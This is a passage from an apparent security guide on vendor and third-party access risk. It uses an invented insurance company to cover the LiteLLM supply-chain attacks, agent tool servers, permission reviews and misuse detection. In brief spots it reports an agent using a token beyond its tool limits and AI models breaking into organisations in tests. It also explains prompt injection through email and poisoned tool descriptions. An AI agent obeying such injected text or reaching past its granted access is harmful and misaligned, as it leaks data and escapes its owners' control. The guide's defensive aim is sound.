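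Four kinds of third-party code commonly run with the company's own permissions. Developers install packages, which are ready-made software, from public registries. Build steps, the programs a build system runs, can read any secret in the same job. Editor extensions can usually read whatever the developer can. Agent tool servers often run under the account of the employee who started them. An inventory of keys and roles would not include any of this code. Pellwick has six vendors, but its agent could easily contain 200 packages, most of them installed only because another package needed them.

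### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 began with a build step and led to a compromised package. Because LiteLLM connects programs to AI services, machines that run it often hold keys to several providers.

The build step was Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security. Mondoo (2026) traces the attack to an earlier breach in late February. After that breach became public on 1 March, Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials over a few days instead of all at once. Mondoo raises the possibility that an attacker used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials as they appeared.

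On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. According to GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attacker also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on a companion tool that runs Trivy in build jobs. A tag is a label on one copy of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it to another, so projects that had chosen an old, trusted version by its tag also got the malware. The malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours, and the companion tool was unsafe for about twelve. Aqua Security reports that the attacker got back in after the first clean-up and published more malicious copies on 22 March.

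LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to check LiteLLM for security flaws. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three weaknesses in this setup. LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy, so the build system fetched a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained static keys for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those keys, even though it didn't need them to scan the code.

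On 24 March the attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. LiteLLM says its current understanding is that the attack was connected to Trivy. Datadog Security Labs says the attack was part of a longer campaign by a group known as TeamPCP, which had also attacked through the security company Checkmarx. Australian police have since charged two alleged members of the group, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

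According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server, so installing that version was probably not enough to trigger the theft. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so any later use of Python on the machine could trigger the theft, even in a program unrelated to LiteLLM. The malware searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM does not own.

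### How long it was online, and how many it reached

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's figure would put the quarantine before that first report, so the two accounts can't both be right. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and has its records. It puts the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC.

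The download counts differ as well. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of "a compromised version", while PyPI counted more than 119,000 across both compromised versions, so InfoQ's figure may cover only one. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because an automated build system can download the same package dozens of times in an afternoon.

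In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that more than 2,500 organisations may have had credentials exposed. That would average about 48 downloads per organisation, which is plausible for build systems. Exposure does not confirm theft, and the number of organisations that lost data is unknown.

### Mercor and its customers

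Mercor, the training-data supplier, is the best-known victim. It confirmed the breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. The malware probably took credentials from a Mercor machine, and somebody then used them to reach Mercor's data, but this sequence is an inference.

Information about the size of the loss comes mainly from the attackers. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and video interviews with contractors. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and Mercor did not confirm the group's list when it confirmed the breach.

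Meta reportedly paused its projects with Mercor, while OpenAI reportedly continued its own and investigated whether its training material had leaked. By July, the breach had cost Mercor Meta's business, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Mercor was by then in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, so investors evidently did not expect the damage to last.

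Mercor's customers had little chance of preventing this. LiteLLM was a fourth party to them, and Trivy was one step further away. To catch the problem by vetting Mercor, they would have had to discover that one of its software suppliers used a scanner without pinning it to a fixed version. Limiting what Mercor held was a much more realistic defence.

### The second malicious release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated testing from publishing and replaced the static PyPI key with Trusted Publishing, a form of identity federation. But on 21 October an attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the new process.

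*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May. Someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public code repository, and the file contained the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

The attack then went as follows:

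1. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent platform.
2. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran build jobs that collected other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to redirect the release system to a malicious copy of the code, failed to get approval, and used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
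5. One stolen token started the release and another approved it.

The approval normally had to come from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably made the attack harder to notice but wasn't necessary for it.

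PyPI stopped distributing the release after about 1 hour 43 minutes. The Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, stayed up for almost another hour while staff woke the people who could remove them. Martin cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release by 26 October.

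### Controls on packages and builds

The two releases allow a rough comparison of the usual controls. The judgements below are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Control | March release | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version with a hash | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Three-day wait | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Checking who built and signed it | Little use, since LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing | No use, since LiteLLM's own system signed it |
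| Build jobs without standing secrets | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to steal |
| Limited outbound connections | Blocks the upload of stolen secrets | Blocks the upload of stolen secrets |

Pinning means naming the exact version to install. A hash is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the installer rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. The hash is necessary because an attacker can change the code behind a trusted version name, as happened with the Trivy tags. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so it doesn't give this protection. The list of versions and hashes also has to cover packages that other packages bring in. LiteLLM's notice warned that agent frameworks and tool servers could have installed the bad versions without the user choosing LiteLLM.

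Many installations have no version pin at all. PyPI used its download records to estimate the share for LiteLLM at 40–50%. The package normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so roughly 258,000 would be expected in the 152 minutes the malware was online. The 119,000 malicious downloads are about 46% of that. This estimate covers installs of one popular package on one day, and busy build systems account for many of them, so the share of companies that don't pin could be quite different.

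Build systems are at greater risk than people because they install packages more often. If Pellwick's build system fetched the newest LiteLLM 20 times a day at random moments, the chance that at least one install fell within the March window would be 1 − (1 − 152/1440)²⁰, or 89%. For an engineer who installs it once a month, the chance would be about 0.4%.

Provenance checks verify where a release came from. PyPI can supply an attestation, a signed statement of which build system produced the file. If an attacker uploaded a release with a stolen key, users could detect it by the missing attestation. Checking the attestation would not have helped users in October because, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware.

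Comparing the release with the public source code would have worked better. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a build instruction that appears in no public version of LiteLLM's code. But Singh also found similar small differences in legitimate releases. A company that flagged every mismatch would get many false alarms, so this check suits security firms and a handful of critical packages.

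A build job should hold only the secrets its task needs. Pellwick could run tests and scans in jobs with no credentials, and give the publishing job a token that expires within minutes. In October the attacker got around a similar separation at LiteLLM by writing new build jobs that requested the secrets. Anyone who can edit the build instructions can do this, so Pellwick should require a second person to approve changes to them and ensure that no token used by software can remove that requirement.

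Limiting outbound connections means listing the addresses a build machine may contact and blocking the rest. The malware sent secrets to models.litellm.cloud in March and to www.litellm.dev in October. An administrator might mistake either for LiteLLM's own site, so the list should include only addresses the build has been shown to need, not ones that look familiar. The October malware also checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of its control server. Most build machines need access to GitHub, so the list would allow that request and block only the connection to the control server.

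### Waiting periods and late security fixes

With a waiting period, an installer ignores any release younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example, and popular Python installers have a setting for it. Recent evidence strongly supports waiting. A one-day wait would have avoided three malicious releases from March. Both LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for less than three hours, and a release of the telephone-software package Telnyx was there for 3 hours 42 minutes.

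However, these attacks were noticed quickly, and a quieter one could stay undetected for longer than the waiting period. In 2024, a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also depends on other people finding the malware. Callum McMahon of the research firm FutureSearch discovered the March attack after it reached his own machine, and if everyone waited three days, such discoveries would come later. This would delay detection less than it might seem, because security researchers scan new packages without putting them to real use. Reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered PyPI's quarantine of Telnyx.

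The more serious drawback is delay in fixing known flaws. After March, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later version once it had verified one. LiteLLM's later *Security Update* disclosed a flaw in how its proxy checks API keys that an attacker could use to send commands to the proxy's database. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a company that stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but still had the flaw.

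Companies that fear bad releases can also get into the habit of running outdated versions. FutureSearch (2026) admits that after its experience in March, it routinely stayed a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It then deployed a version with a billing bug that LiteLLM's developers had fixed three weeks earlier.

LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can immediately learn from a public patch how to exploit the flaw, before users upgrade. It plans a private registry that provides the most serious fixes before their public release. LiteLLM is promoting its own service, but the reasoning is sound, and it makes a month's wait for every update hard to defend.

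PyPI recommends combining the wait with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. A sensible rule for Pellwick would be to wait three days before installing ordinary releases, but to install fixes for serious flaws in code it uses the same day. The exception should require an entry in an independent vulnerability database, because an attacker who controls a release can also write "urgent security fix" in its release notes.

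A company can first run an urgent update in an isolated build job that has no secrets or outside connections. Running it there for an hour would expose crude malware, but not malware that waits longer before acting.

### Extensions

Companies should keep a list of approved editor extensions, because developers install extensions as casually as browser add-ons and the extensions update automatically. The list should record each extension's publisher, version and hash as well as its name. The tampered extension at Cursor had the same name as a legitimate one, so any company that approved it by name alone would have accepted the altered copy. Companies should also distribute approved copies from their own store.

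This is tedious for a small company. Pellwick could instead allow about 20 extensions, turn off automatic updates and install new versions once a month, with the same exception for security fixes. It should also keep production credentials off developers' machines. Checking a hash only confirms that the file is the one somebody approved, so an approved extension could still steal any credentials stored there.

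### Whose identity an agent's tool uses

Agent tool servers can carry malware like any other software. McMahon reportedly received the malicious version of LiteLLM when a Model Context Protocol (MCP) plugin in his code editor installed it automatically. A tool server also determines whose permissions each of the agent's requests will use.

| Arrangement | What a request can reach | Name in the logs |
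|---|---|---|
| Local server started by an employee | Whatever the employee's account can reach | The employee |
| Shared server with a service account | Whatever the service account can reach, whoever is asking | The service account |
| Remote server using the employee's OAuth token | What the employee can reach, within the token's limits | The employee, and ideally the app |

Suppose Pellwick sets up a shared server that an agent uses to look up claims. A trainee may open only the 40 claims assigned to her, but the server's service account can read all 60,000. Unless the server checks who is asking, she could get any claim through the agent, and the log would show only the service account. A request should reach only the records that both the user and the tool are allowed to see.

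With a local server, the tool gets all of U instead. An engineer who wants an agent to read one folder may start a server that can read every file in her account, including saved passwords. The server's settings may restrict it to that folder, but the vendor's code enforces them, so they don't protect her if that code is malicious. A container, a sealed-off environment with only the files the server needs, puts the limit outside the vendor's control.

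A tool can also have more access than its name suggests. A tool called "look up claim" might connect to the database with a password that lets it delete claims. The employee who approves it sees the name and a description, both written by the vendor. Pellwick should check the credential itself and, for this tool, create a read-only one.

Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If an agent has one tool that reads incoming email and another that sends messages, a stranger can email it hidden instructions that it may follow, which is known as prompt injection. The agent could then forward private records using permissions that an employee properly gave it. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message helps only if there are few messages. An agent that reads text from strangers should preferably have no tool that can send data outside the company.

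### Coding agents

A coding agent usually has a command line, so limits on its other tools do little to restrict it. If Pellwick gives the agent a read-only database tool but leaves an administrator's password in a nearby settings file, the agent can read the password and connect to the database directly, as the agent at PocketOS did with an unrelated token.

LiteLLM's agent platform had the same weakness on a larger scale because it held the organisation owner's token. Jensen and Wang add that GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor login, so the attacker bypassed the extra checks that normally protect sensitive settings.

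A coding agent should have its own service account. For Pellwick, that account could create branches and propose changes in two named repositories, but not approve changes, edit build instructions or read the build system's secrets. The account's token should expire when the task ends. Using a separate account also makes it possible to tell the agent's changes from the engineer's in the logs.

The agent should run in a container or on a temporary machine with only the repository it is working on. Some tasks will fail because the agent can't reach something it needs, and an engineer will have to add the missing access. These failures are a real drawback when agents work unattended overnight, but they are much less disruptive than an incident like LiteLLM's, after which the company revoked every token for every internal system and vendor.

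### When a tool changes after approval

A vendor can change a tool after a company has approved it. The email tool postmark-mcp, whose author had no connection with the email company Postmark, went through 15 harmless versions. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that version 1.0.16 contained an extra line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The tool had the same name and purpose as before, and it already had permission to send email.

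Local servers are fairly easy to control because they are packages that the company can pin to a specific version. Many setup guides instead suggest a command that fetches the newest version, which undoes any earlier review. An auditor can find unpinned servers by checking the agents' settings files for entries without a version number.

Remote servers are harder to check because the vendor can change the code without anyone installing anything. Pellwick can save a hash of each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and if any of these change, block the tool until somebody has reviewed the change. The model reads the description, so new wording can alter how the agent behaves. But a vendor, or an intruder at the vendor, could leave the description alone and start copying the data that passes through. Pellwick would have no way to detect this, so a remote tool's credential should give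 access only to data that Pellwick would be willing to store with that vendor.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) reports the results of automated scans of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. The scans found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% of the servers and "tool poisoning", meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5%, or about 104 servers. Automated scanners miss some real problems and report some false ones. The study also did not weight servers by use, so the risk for a company that installs only popular ones could be much lower.

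Astrix Security, which sells software for managing such credentials, examined more than 5,200 servers the same year. It found that 53% relied on static keys or similar long-lived secrets, while only 8.5% used OAuth. Both studies predate much of the growth in agents, so the percentages have probably changed. A company choosing a server today can check in a few minutes whether the server accepts a short-lived, read-only credential. If it accepts only a permanent key, that key should grant as little access as possible.

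## Running a permission review

An access grant that fitted the vendor's task when an engineer created it can become too broad as projects end, contractors leave and software changes. A permission review is a recurring check that starts from the inventory of grants and ends with a decision to keep, narrow or remove each one.

### The procedure

1. Fix the scope by naming the systems and vendors under review and writing down what the review leaves out.
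2. Export the current grants from each system.
3. Match each grant to a current employee who owns it and to a live contract.
4. Compare the permissions the grant gives with the ones the vendor has used.
5. Decide to keep, narrow or remove the grant, and record the reason.
6. Make the change.
7. Test that the removed access fails.

The exports have to come from the systems themselves because a spreadsheet shows only what somebody believed when they last edited it. If an export contains a grant missing from the inventory, the reviewer should find out who created the grant and why it wasn't in the inventory.

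If a grant has no owner, the company should assign one within a few days or suspend the grant. It should normally revoke any grant that has no active contract behind it. Free apps are an exception because they may never have had a contract, but a current employee has to give a business reason for keeping them.

The owner usually knows the vendor's task best but also has the most to lose if something breaks. For vendors whose access could do the most harm, a second person from outside the owner's team should confirm each decision. Suspending a grant for two weeks before deleting it is safer because an administrator can restore it in minutes if a job fails, though two weeks may miss a job that runs once a quarter.

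### Comparing granted and used permissions

Cloud providers keep usage records that make the fourth step much faster. AWS records when each role and user last tried to access each service. For many services, it also records the last attempt at each management action, such as creating or deleting a resource. The service-level records go back at least 400 days in most regions, and new activity appears within four hours.

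A policy analyser compares these records with the permissions in force. Permissions that an identity has but did not use during the chosen period are candidates for removal. If an identity has 14 permissions and used five of them, nine are candidates.

Google's analyser also predicts which unused permissions an identity will probably need. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, it looks at up to 90 days of use, then applies a machine-learning model. If people who use permissions A and B often use C as well, the model may suggest keeping C for somebody who has used only A and B. This prevents some breakages, but it also means that an unused permission can pass the analysis. The tool never applies its own recommendations, so a person still has to accept or dismiss each one.

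AWS can also generate a new policy from an identity's recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that this policy may be too strict, so it is best treated as a first draft.

### What usage records miss

Jobs that run rarely are the best-known problem. With a 90-day window, a permission for a yearly task looks unused for most of the year. The 400-day AWS record will usually include the last run, but it gives only the date. The searchable event history in CloudTrail, the AWS log of who did what, covers only the past 90 days, so a company can see what a role did before then only if it stored its own logs.

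*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) points out that policies inferred from logs miss the permissions needed by code that hasn't run yet. Its tool, PrivLess, works out the necessary permissions from the source code instead. This complements log analysis well for a company's own programs, but customers can rarely read a vendor's code.

Records of data access are often missing too. The AWS action records exclude data operations, such as reading a file in a bucket. A reviewer at Pellwick might see that the company's inference host used the storage service yesterday, but not whether it copied a model. To find out, Pellwick needs data-access logs for the bucket, which a company generally has to turn on and pay for.

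The AWS record covers permissions attached to identities in the customer's account but omits access granted by a bucket's own policy. A vendor that uses such a policy to enter from its own AWS account could therefore read files every day without appearing in the record. AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM* warns customers not to base permission decisions solely on the absence of tracking information.

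Google's analyser skips any grant with a condition attached, such as an end date. Careful customers add these conditions to vendor grants, so they have to compare their best-designed grants with the logs by hand.

Recorded use is also weak evidence of need. AWS counts failed attempts as use, and Google Cloud counts a permission as used even if a program only checks whether it has that permission. An attacker's activity also counts as use. The intruder who entered Uber's storage environment on 7 October used the vendor's valid credentials, so a review the following week would have found the grant in active use.

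Kern (2026) notes in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, a dissertation on identity and access management, that access logs cannot reveal that a permission is excessive if somebody is using it. The reviewer has to ask what job uses the permission, where the requests come from and whether the job would fail without it.

### Sixty grants at Pellwick

Pellwick reviews all six of its vendors on 4 December 2026. The exports contain 60 grants, 18 of which have not been used for 90 days. More than half of the grants belong to the medical coders, because each coder has a separate account with separate permissions.

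| Vendor | Grants | Unused, removed | Unused, kept | In use, narrowed | In use, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coders | 32 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Integrator | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Red team | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inference host | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tracing tool | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meeting-notes app | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 16 | 2 | 15 | 27 |

Pellwick removes 16 grants. Eight belonged to four coders whose project ended on 31 August, and four belonged to an integrator's engineer who left on 17 July. The other four are two red-team keys from an earlier test, an old key for the tracing tool, and the notes app's permission to read contacts.

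The narrowing takes more thought because somebody is using these grants:

- Six coders who handle only dental claims lose access to the rest of the labelling store.
- The inference host's permissions to list and read files now cover only the folder of approved models.
- The tracing tool's key can call only the model that grades answers, up to a daily spending limit.
- The notes app can open one folder of meeting notes instead of all the chief engineer's documents.
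- The integrator can still start deployments, but five of its permissions no longer let it read the build system's stored secrets or edit the jobs that use them.

Fourteen of the 31 changes apply to the coders, whose grants could do little harm. The single change to the notes app matters far more because it lowers the app's worst-case harm score from 276 points to at most 10, if Pellwick also replaces the build-system key in its deployment guide.

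### A borderline decision

Pellwick keeps two unused grants, both for yearly tasks. One lets the integrator renew the certificate on an insurer's connection each June, and the decision about whether to keep the other is harder.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Grant | The integrator's deployment service may run the job that restores the claims database from a backup |
| Last use | 18 March 2026, 261 days before the review |
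| Owner | Pellwick's head of operations, by name |
| Contract | Live until 30 June 2027 |
| Purpose | Yearly recovery drill, next due on 17 March 2027 |
| Reach | Creates a copy of the database in an isolated account, which the service cannot open |
| Case for removal | Nobody needs it before March, the integrator is the highest-ranked vendor, and recreating the grant takes an hour |
| Case for keeping | It is the fastest way to recover from a real loss of data, when the employee who could recreate it may be unavailable |
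| Decision | Keep, with an alert on any use outside the drill |
| Next check | 31 March 2027, with removal if the drill has not taken place |

The owner's word alone would be weak support for keeping the grant, so the reviewer also checks the record of the March drill and the calendar entry for the next one. The deciding reason to keep it is that the service can start the job but cannot edit it, read the restored copy or overwrite the live database. If the service could read the copy, a thief could use that access to obtain every claim, and Pellwick should instead remove the grant and recreate it each March.

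Another reviewer could reasonably remove it anyway. The written reasons let that person see what the decision depended on.

### Testing that the access has gone

Pellwick tests each removal by trying the old credential, which should be refused. Each narrowed grant needs two tests, one to check that the permitted action still works and one to check that the removed action fails. For example, the inference host should be able to read an approved model but not an unreleased one. The 16 removals and 15 narrowed grants require 46 tests in total.

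A network restriction can also cause a refusal, so the test should run from a permitted address, with the vendor's help if necessary. Tokens issued before the change may work until they expire, so if access still works in the first hour, the test should be repeated later.

Suppose 15 of the 16 removals pass the test, but one former coder can still log in to the labelling tool with a separate password. Without the test, the review record would have listed that coder's access as removed.

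### How often to review

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies usually have to review access yearly and that some do it quarterly. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, gives six months as an example. The EU's code of practice sets six months as the maximum interval for unreleased weights. None of these intervals is based on evidence about how quickly vendor access goes out of date.

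Reachable harm is a better basis for setting the interval than a single date for everyone. Pellwick could use this schedule:

| Vendors | Regular review |
|---|---|
| Integrator, meeting-notes app, tracing tool | Every three months |
| Inference host | Every six months |
| Medical coders, red team | Every year, and at the end of each project |

After the December review, the first row covers 16 grants, which two people could check in a morning.

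Some events should trigger a review before the next scheduled one. When a contract or a contractor's assignment ends, Pellwick should remove the access that day. When a project changes, the owner should check its grants within a week. If a vendor reports a breach, Pellwick should immediately review all of that vendor's grants, though it may have to cut off the vendor's access first. An owner who resigns should hand over each grant before leaving.

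These triggers work only if someone tells the access team. Purchasing staff know when a contract ends, and the staffing firm knows when a coder leaves, but neither can usually close an account. Pellwick can set its contract system to notify the access team on each end date. It has to rely on the vendor's promise to report departures, which is one reason to keep the yearly review of the coders.

### Periodic and continuous review

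Software can do part of this work every day. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* explains that Security Hub customers automatically get an analyser, at no extra cost, that checks roles and users against recorded activity. The IAM Access Analyzer check for outside accounts, which helped build the inventory, can run alongside it.

Continuous checks are much faster than quarterly reviews at finding what a system records. Under quarterly reviews, a grant that becomes unnecessary stays in place for about a month and a half on average before anyone checks it, and a newly public bucket could go unnoticed just as long. But the software can't detect that a project has been cancelled, or that a vendor now needs 100 records instead of all of them. It also covers only the systems it connects to, so an AWS analyser will not find a guest in a chat channel or an app that reads an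 employee's documents.

Pellwick should check continuously for outside access and unused credentials, and use the periodic review to ask whether the purpose of each permission still holds. Someone has to be responsible for reading the daily findings, because unread findings are no better than an overdue review.

### Reviewers who keep everything

The best figures on how reviewers decide come from reviews of employees' access. *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) examines one quarterly review at a large European company, in which 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided. Because they left almost four times as many permissions undecided as they removed, a company needs a rule for undecided permissions. Suspending them at the deadline is safer than keeping them by default.

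Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2% with estimates from ten experienced practitioners, who put the share of excessive permissions at 22.8% on average. The gap is suggestive, but the practitioners were making informed guesses about companies in general. This company also reviewed access every quarter, so earlier reviews may have removed much of the excess.

Groll and colleagues found more direct evidence that reviewers made mistakes. They trained a small model on each reviewer's decisions. To check a reviewer, they had the other reviewers' models vote on every permission that reviewer had kept, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. Within one large application, the method flagged 33 decisions as suspicious, and the companies' experts confirmed 30 as wrong. The flags were reliable, but this result doesn't show how many errors the method missed.

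Four of the errors concerned two employees who had left the company. Their manager knew and marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who did not know they had left approved four others. Pellwick could easily make the same mistake with contractors, so it should ask the staffing firm for a current list of names before the review starts.

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To authorize or not authorize*, interviewed people about permission reviews and found that the main difficulties were scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Incentives probably also matter. Baumer and colleagues point out that a wrong removal is soon noticed and one person is blamed for it, while a wrong approval stays hidden and earlier reviewers share the blame.

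Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security. Each reviewed 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department, using a one-page guide with enough information to get every answer right. Half of the permissions were excessive. One group saw "keep" already selected, another saw "remove", and a third had no preset choice.

| | No preset | Preset to keep | Preset to remove |
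|---|---|---|---|
| Share of permissions kept (correct answer 50%) | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| Excessive share of what remained | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |

The preset changed how many permissions the students removed but did not significantly change the quality of their decisions. Students in the "remove" group also removed more of the access that people needed. About a fifth of the permissions the students kept were excessive, even though they faced no office politics and had all the answers on one page.

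Students have less at stake than managers, and real reviewers rarely have such a clear guide, so the exact percentages won't carry over. Two of the researchers work for the company whose review software the experiment used, although the result does little to recommend a simple preset.

Pellwick's best defence is probably to ask reviewers for fewer decisions and give them more information about each one. For example, the decision is easy when a reviewer can see that the integrator's engineer left in July and that nobody has used his account since.

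### Auditing a review

An auditor who judges a finished review needs more than the signed summary. The request should include:

- the raw exports from each system, with their dates
- the list of current contracts and contractors
- each decision, with its author, time and reason
- the systems' own change logs
- the results of the tests on removed access
- all exceptions, with their end dates

The change logs are especially useful because they record when an administrator changed a grant. Kern argues that they are easy to obtain, since identity-management systems already keep them to meet legal requirements. Auditors can also use them to find permissions that should have been removed when somebody changed jobs. At a large pharmaceutical-technology company, Kern and colleagues used past job changes to learn which permissions normally go with which jobs. They found 1,157 role assignments that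 contradicted strong patterns. The company's experts thought some were probably excessive but did not have time to check them all. An auditor at Pellwick could look for coders who moved to a new project and kept their access to the old one.

The auditor should sample from a fresh export that they run or watch someone run, because a sample from the company's own list cannot include a grant that the list omits. The auditor should also check that sampled live grants appear in the review and that sampled review decisions took effect in the system.

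With only 60 grants, the auditor can check every one. If one of the 16 removals did not take effect, checking a random half of them would have a 50% chance of missing it. In a large company, the auditor can check a random sample of removals instead. If 5% of all removals failed, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one failure. The auditor should also check every grant held by the highest-ranked vendors, and report those results separately because they do not represent the rest.

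The auditor can repeat several tests by trying to use some of the removed access, rerunning the usage comparison for a few vendors, and asking owners to explain their grants without notes. A stricter test is based on how crowdsourced data-labeling projects check their workers, using items whose answers are already known. Before the next review, someone outside the review team could add three unnecessary grants to an empty storage bucket. A reviewer who approves all three is probably not reading them. Whoever added the grants must delete any that remain after the review.

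Some patterns suggest that a review took place only on paper:

- Reviewers made dozens of decisions within a minute or two.
- Every decision has the same reason. One expert told Baumer and colleagues about a reviewer who typed question marks into every compulsory note.
- The decision record lists removals that do not appear in the change logs.
- The same "temporary" exception has survived several reviews.
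- People approved their own access or their own vendor's access without a second check.

In the student experiment, time spent did not correlate significantly with quality overall. But the six people who finished in six minutes or less, about two seconds per decision, averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 91% for all participants. Six people are too few to set a threshold, so a very fast review is a reason to recheck the decisions, not to reject them. A review that removed nothing may also be honest if the previous one was thorough and recent.

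### Measures

A few numbers show whether the reviews are working. These are Pellwick's:

| Measure | Before the review | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grants with a named, current owner | 51 of 60 (85%) | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| Grants unused for 90 days | 18 of 60 (30%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Removals that passed the first test | Not applicable | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Median time from the end of a contract or assignment to removal | 1.5 days, wrongly calculated | 95 days |

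The last measure is easy to get wrong because a calculation that counts only completed removals leaves out forgotten accounts until somebody finds them. Forgetting more accounts can therefore make the figure look better. During 2026, nine outside workers finished their assignments. Pellwick closed the accounts of four within one, one, two and three days, a median of 1.5 days. It forgot the other five until the December review, when four of those workers had been gone for 95 days and one for 140. Pellwick should include every departure and count the days so far for any account that is still open.

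The other measures can mislead too. A company can reach 100% ownership by putting one manager's name on every grant, so the auditor should check how many grants each person owns. If a vendor's program tests its connection every night, an unnecessary grant will look used. It also helps to track how much harm each vendor could do, since removing eight old coder grants improves the percentages far more than narrowing the notes app's access, even though the narrowing did much more to protect Pellwick.

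## Detecting misuse and cutting a vendor off

Pellwick, the invented insurance-claims company, still has 44 live grants after its December review, and a thief could use any of them. When a request arrives, the cloud provider checks that the credential is valid and that the policy allows the action, but it cannot check who is using the credential. A thief who uses the inference host's token to read an approved model leaves much the same log entry as the host does, which is why Uber's monitoring raised no alert in October.

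Microsoft (2026) describes a similar problem with a group it calls Storm-2949. Intruders who take over cloud identities can spread by using ordinary administrative features, and often leave fewer traces than those who break into machines. Trend Micro adds that attacks through OAuth grants rarely trigger standard detection. Both companies sell detection software, but victims' experience supports their claims. According to The Deep View, Anthropic said that none of the three organisations its models broke into during tests at Irregular had noticed the intrusions.

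### What gives a thief away

The thief usually wants something different from what the vendor wants, and the difference can show up in the logs.

| Signal | Example at Pellwick | Log needed | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network origin | A coder's account logs in from another country | Sign-in and request logs with source addresses | 12 months |
| Unusual volume or hours | A coder opens 90 claims at 3 am | Data-access logs with times and sizes | 13 months |
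| Objects never read before | The notes app opens last year's board minutes | Data-access logs that name each file or record | 13 months |
| Use after a project ended | Someone tries a key from August's labelling project in November | Sign-in logs that include refused attempts, and a list of end dates | 12 months after the end date |
| Use of a planted decoy | Someone tries a fake database password | The decoy's own alert, and a record of where each decoy is | As long as the decoy exists |

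The retention periods are judgements. Thirteen months is enough to show that a yearly job also ran last year.

A network alert won't catch a thief who works from inside the vendor's systems. Monitoring traffic volume can also fail. Suppose Pellwick's inference host starts 20 servers a day and each one loads a 140-gigabyte model. A thief who copies the model once adds only 5% to the day's traffic, too little to stand out. Pellwick could detect the extra copy by comparing the number of copies with the number of server starts, but it would need the host's records.

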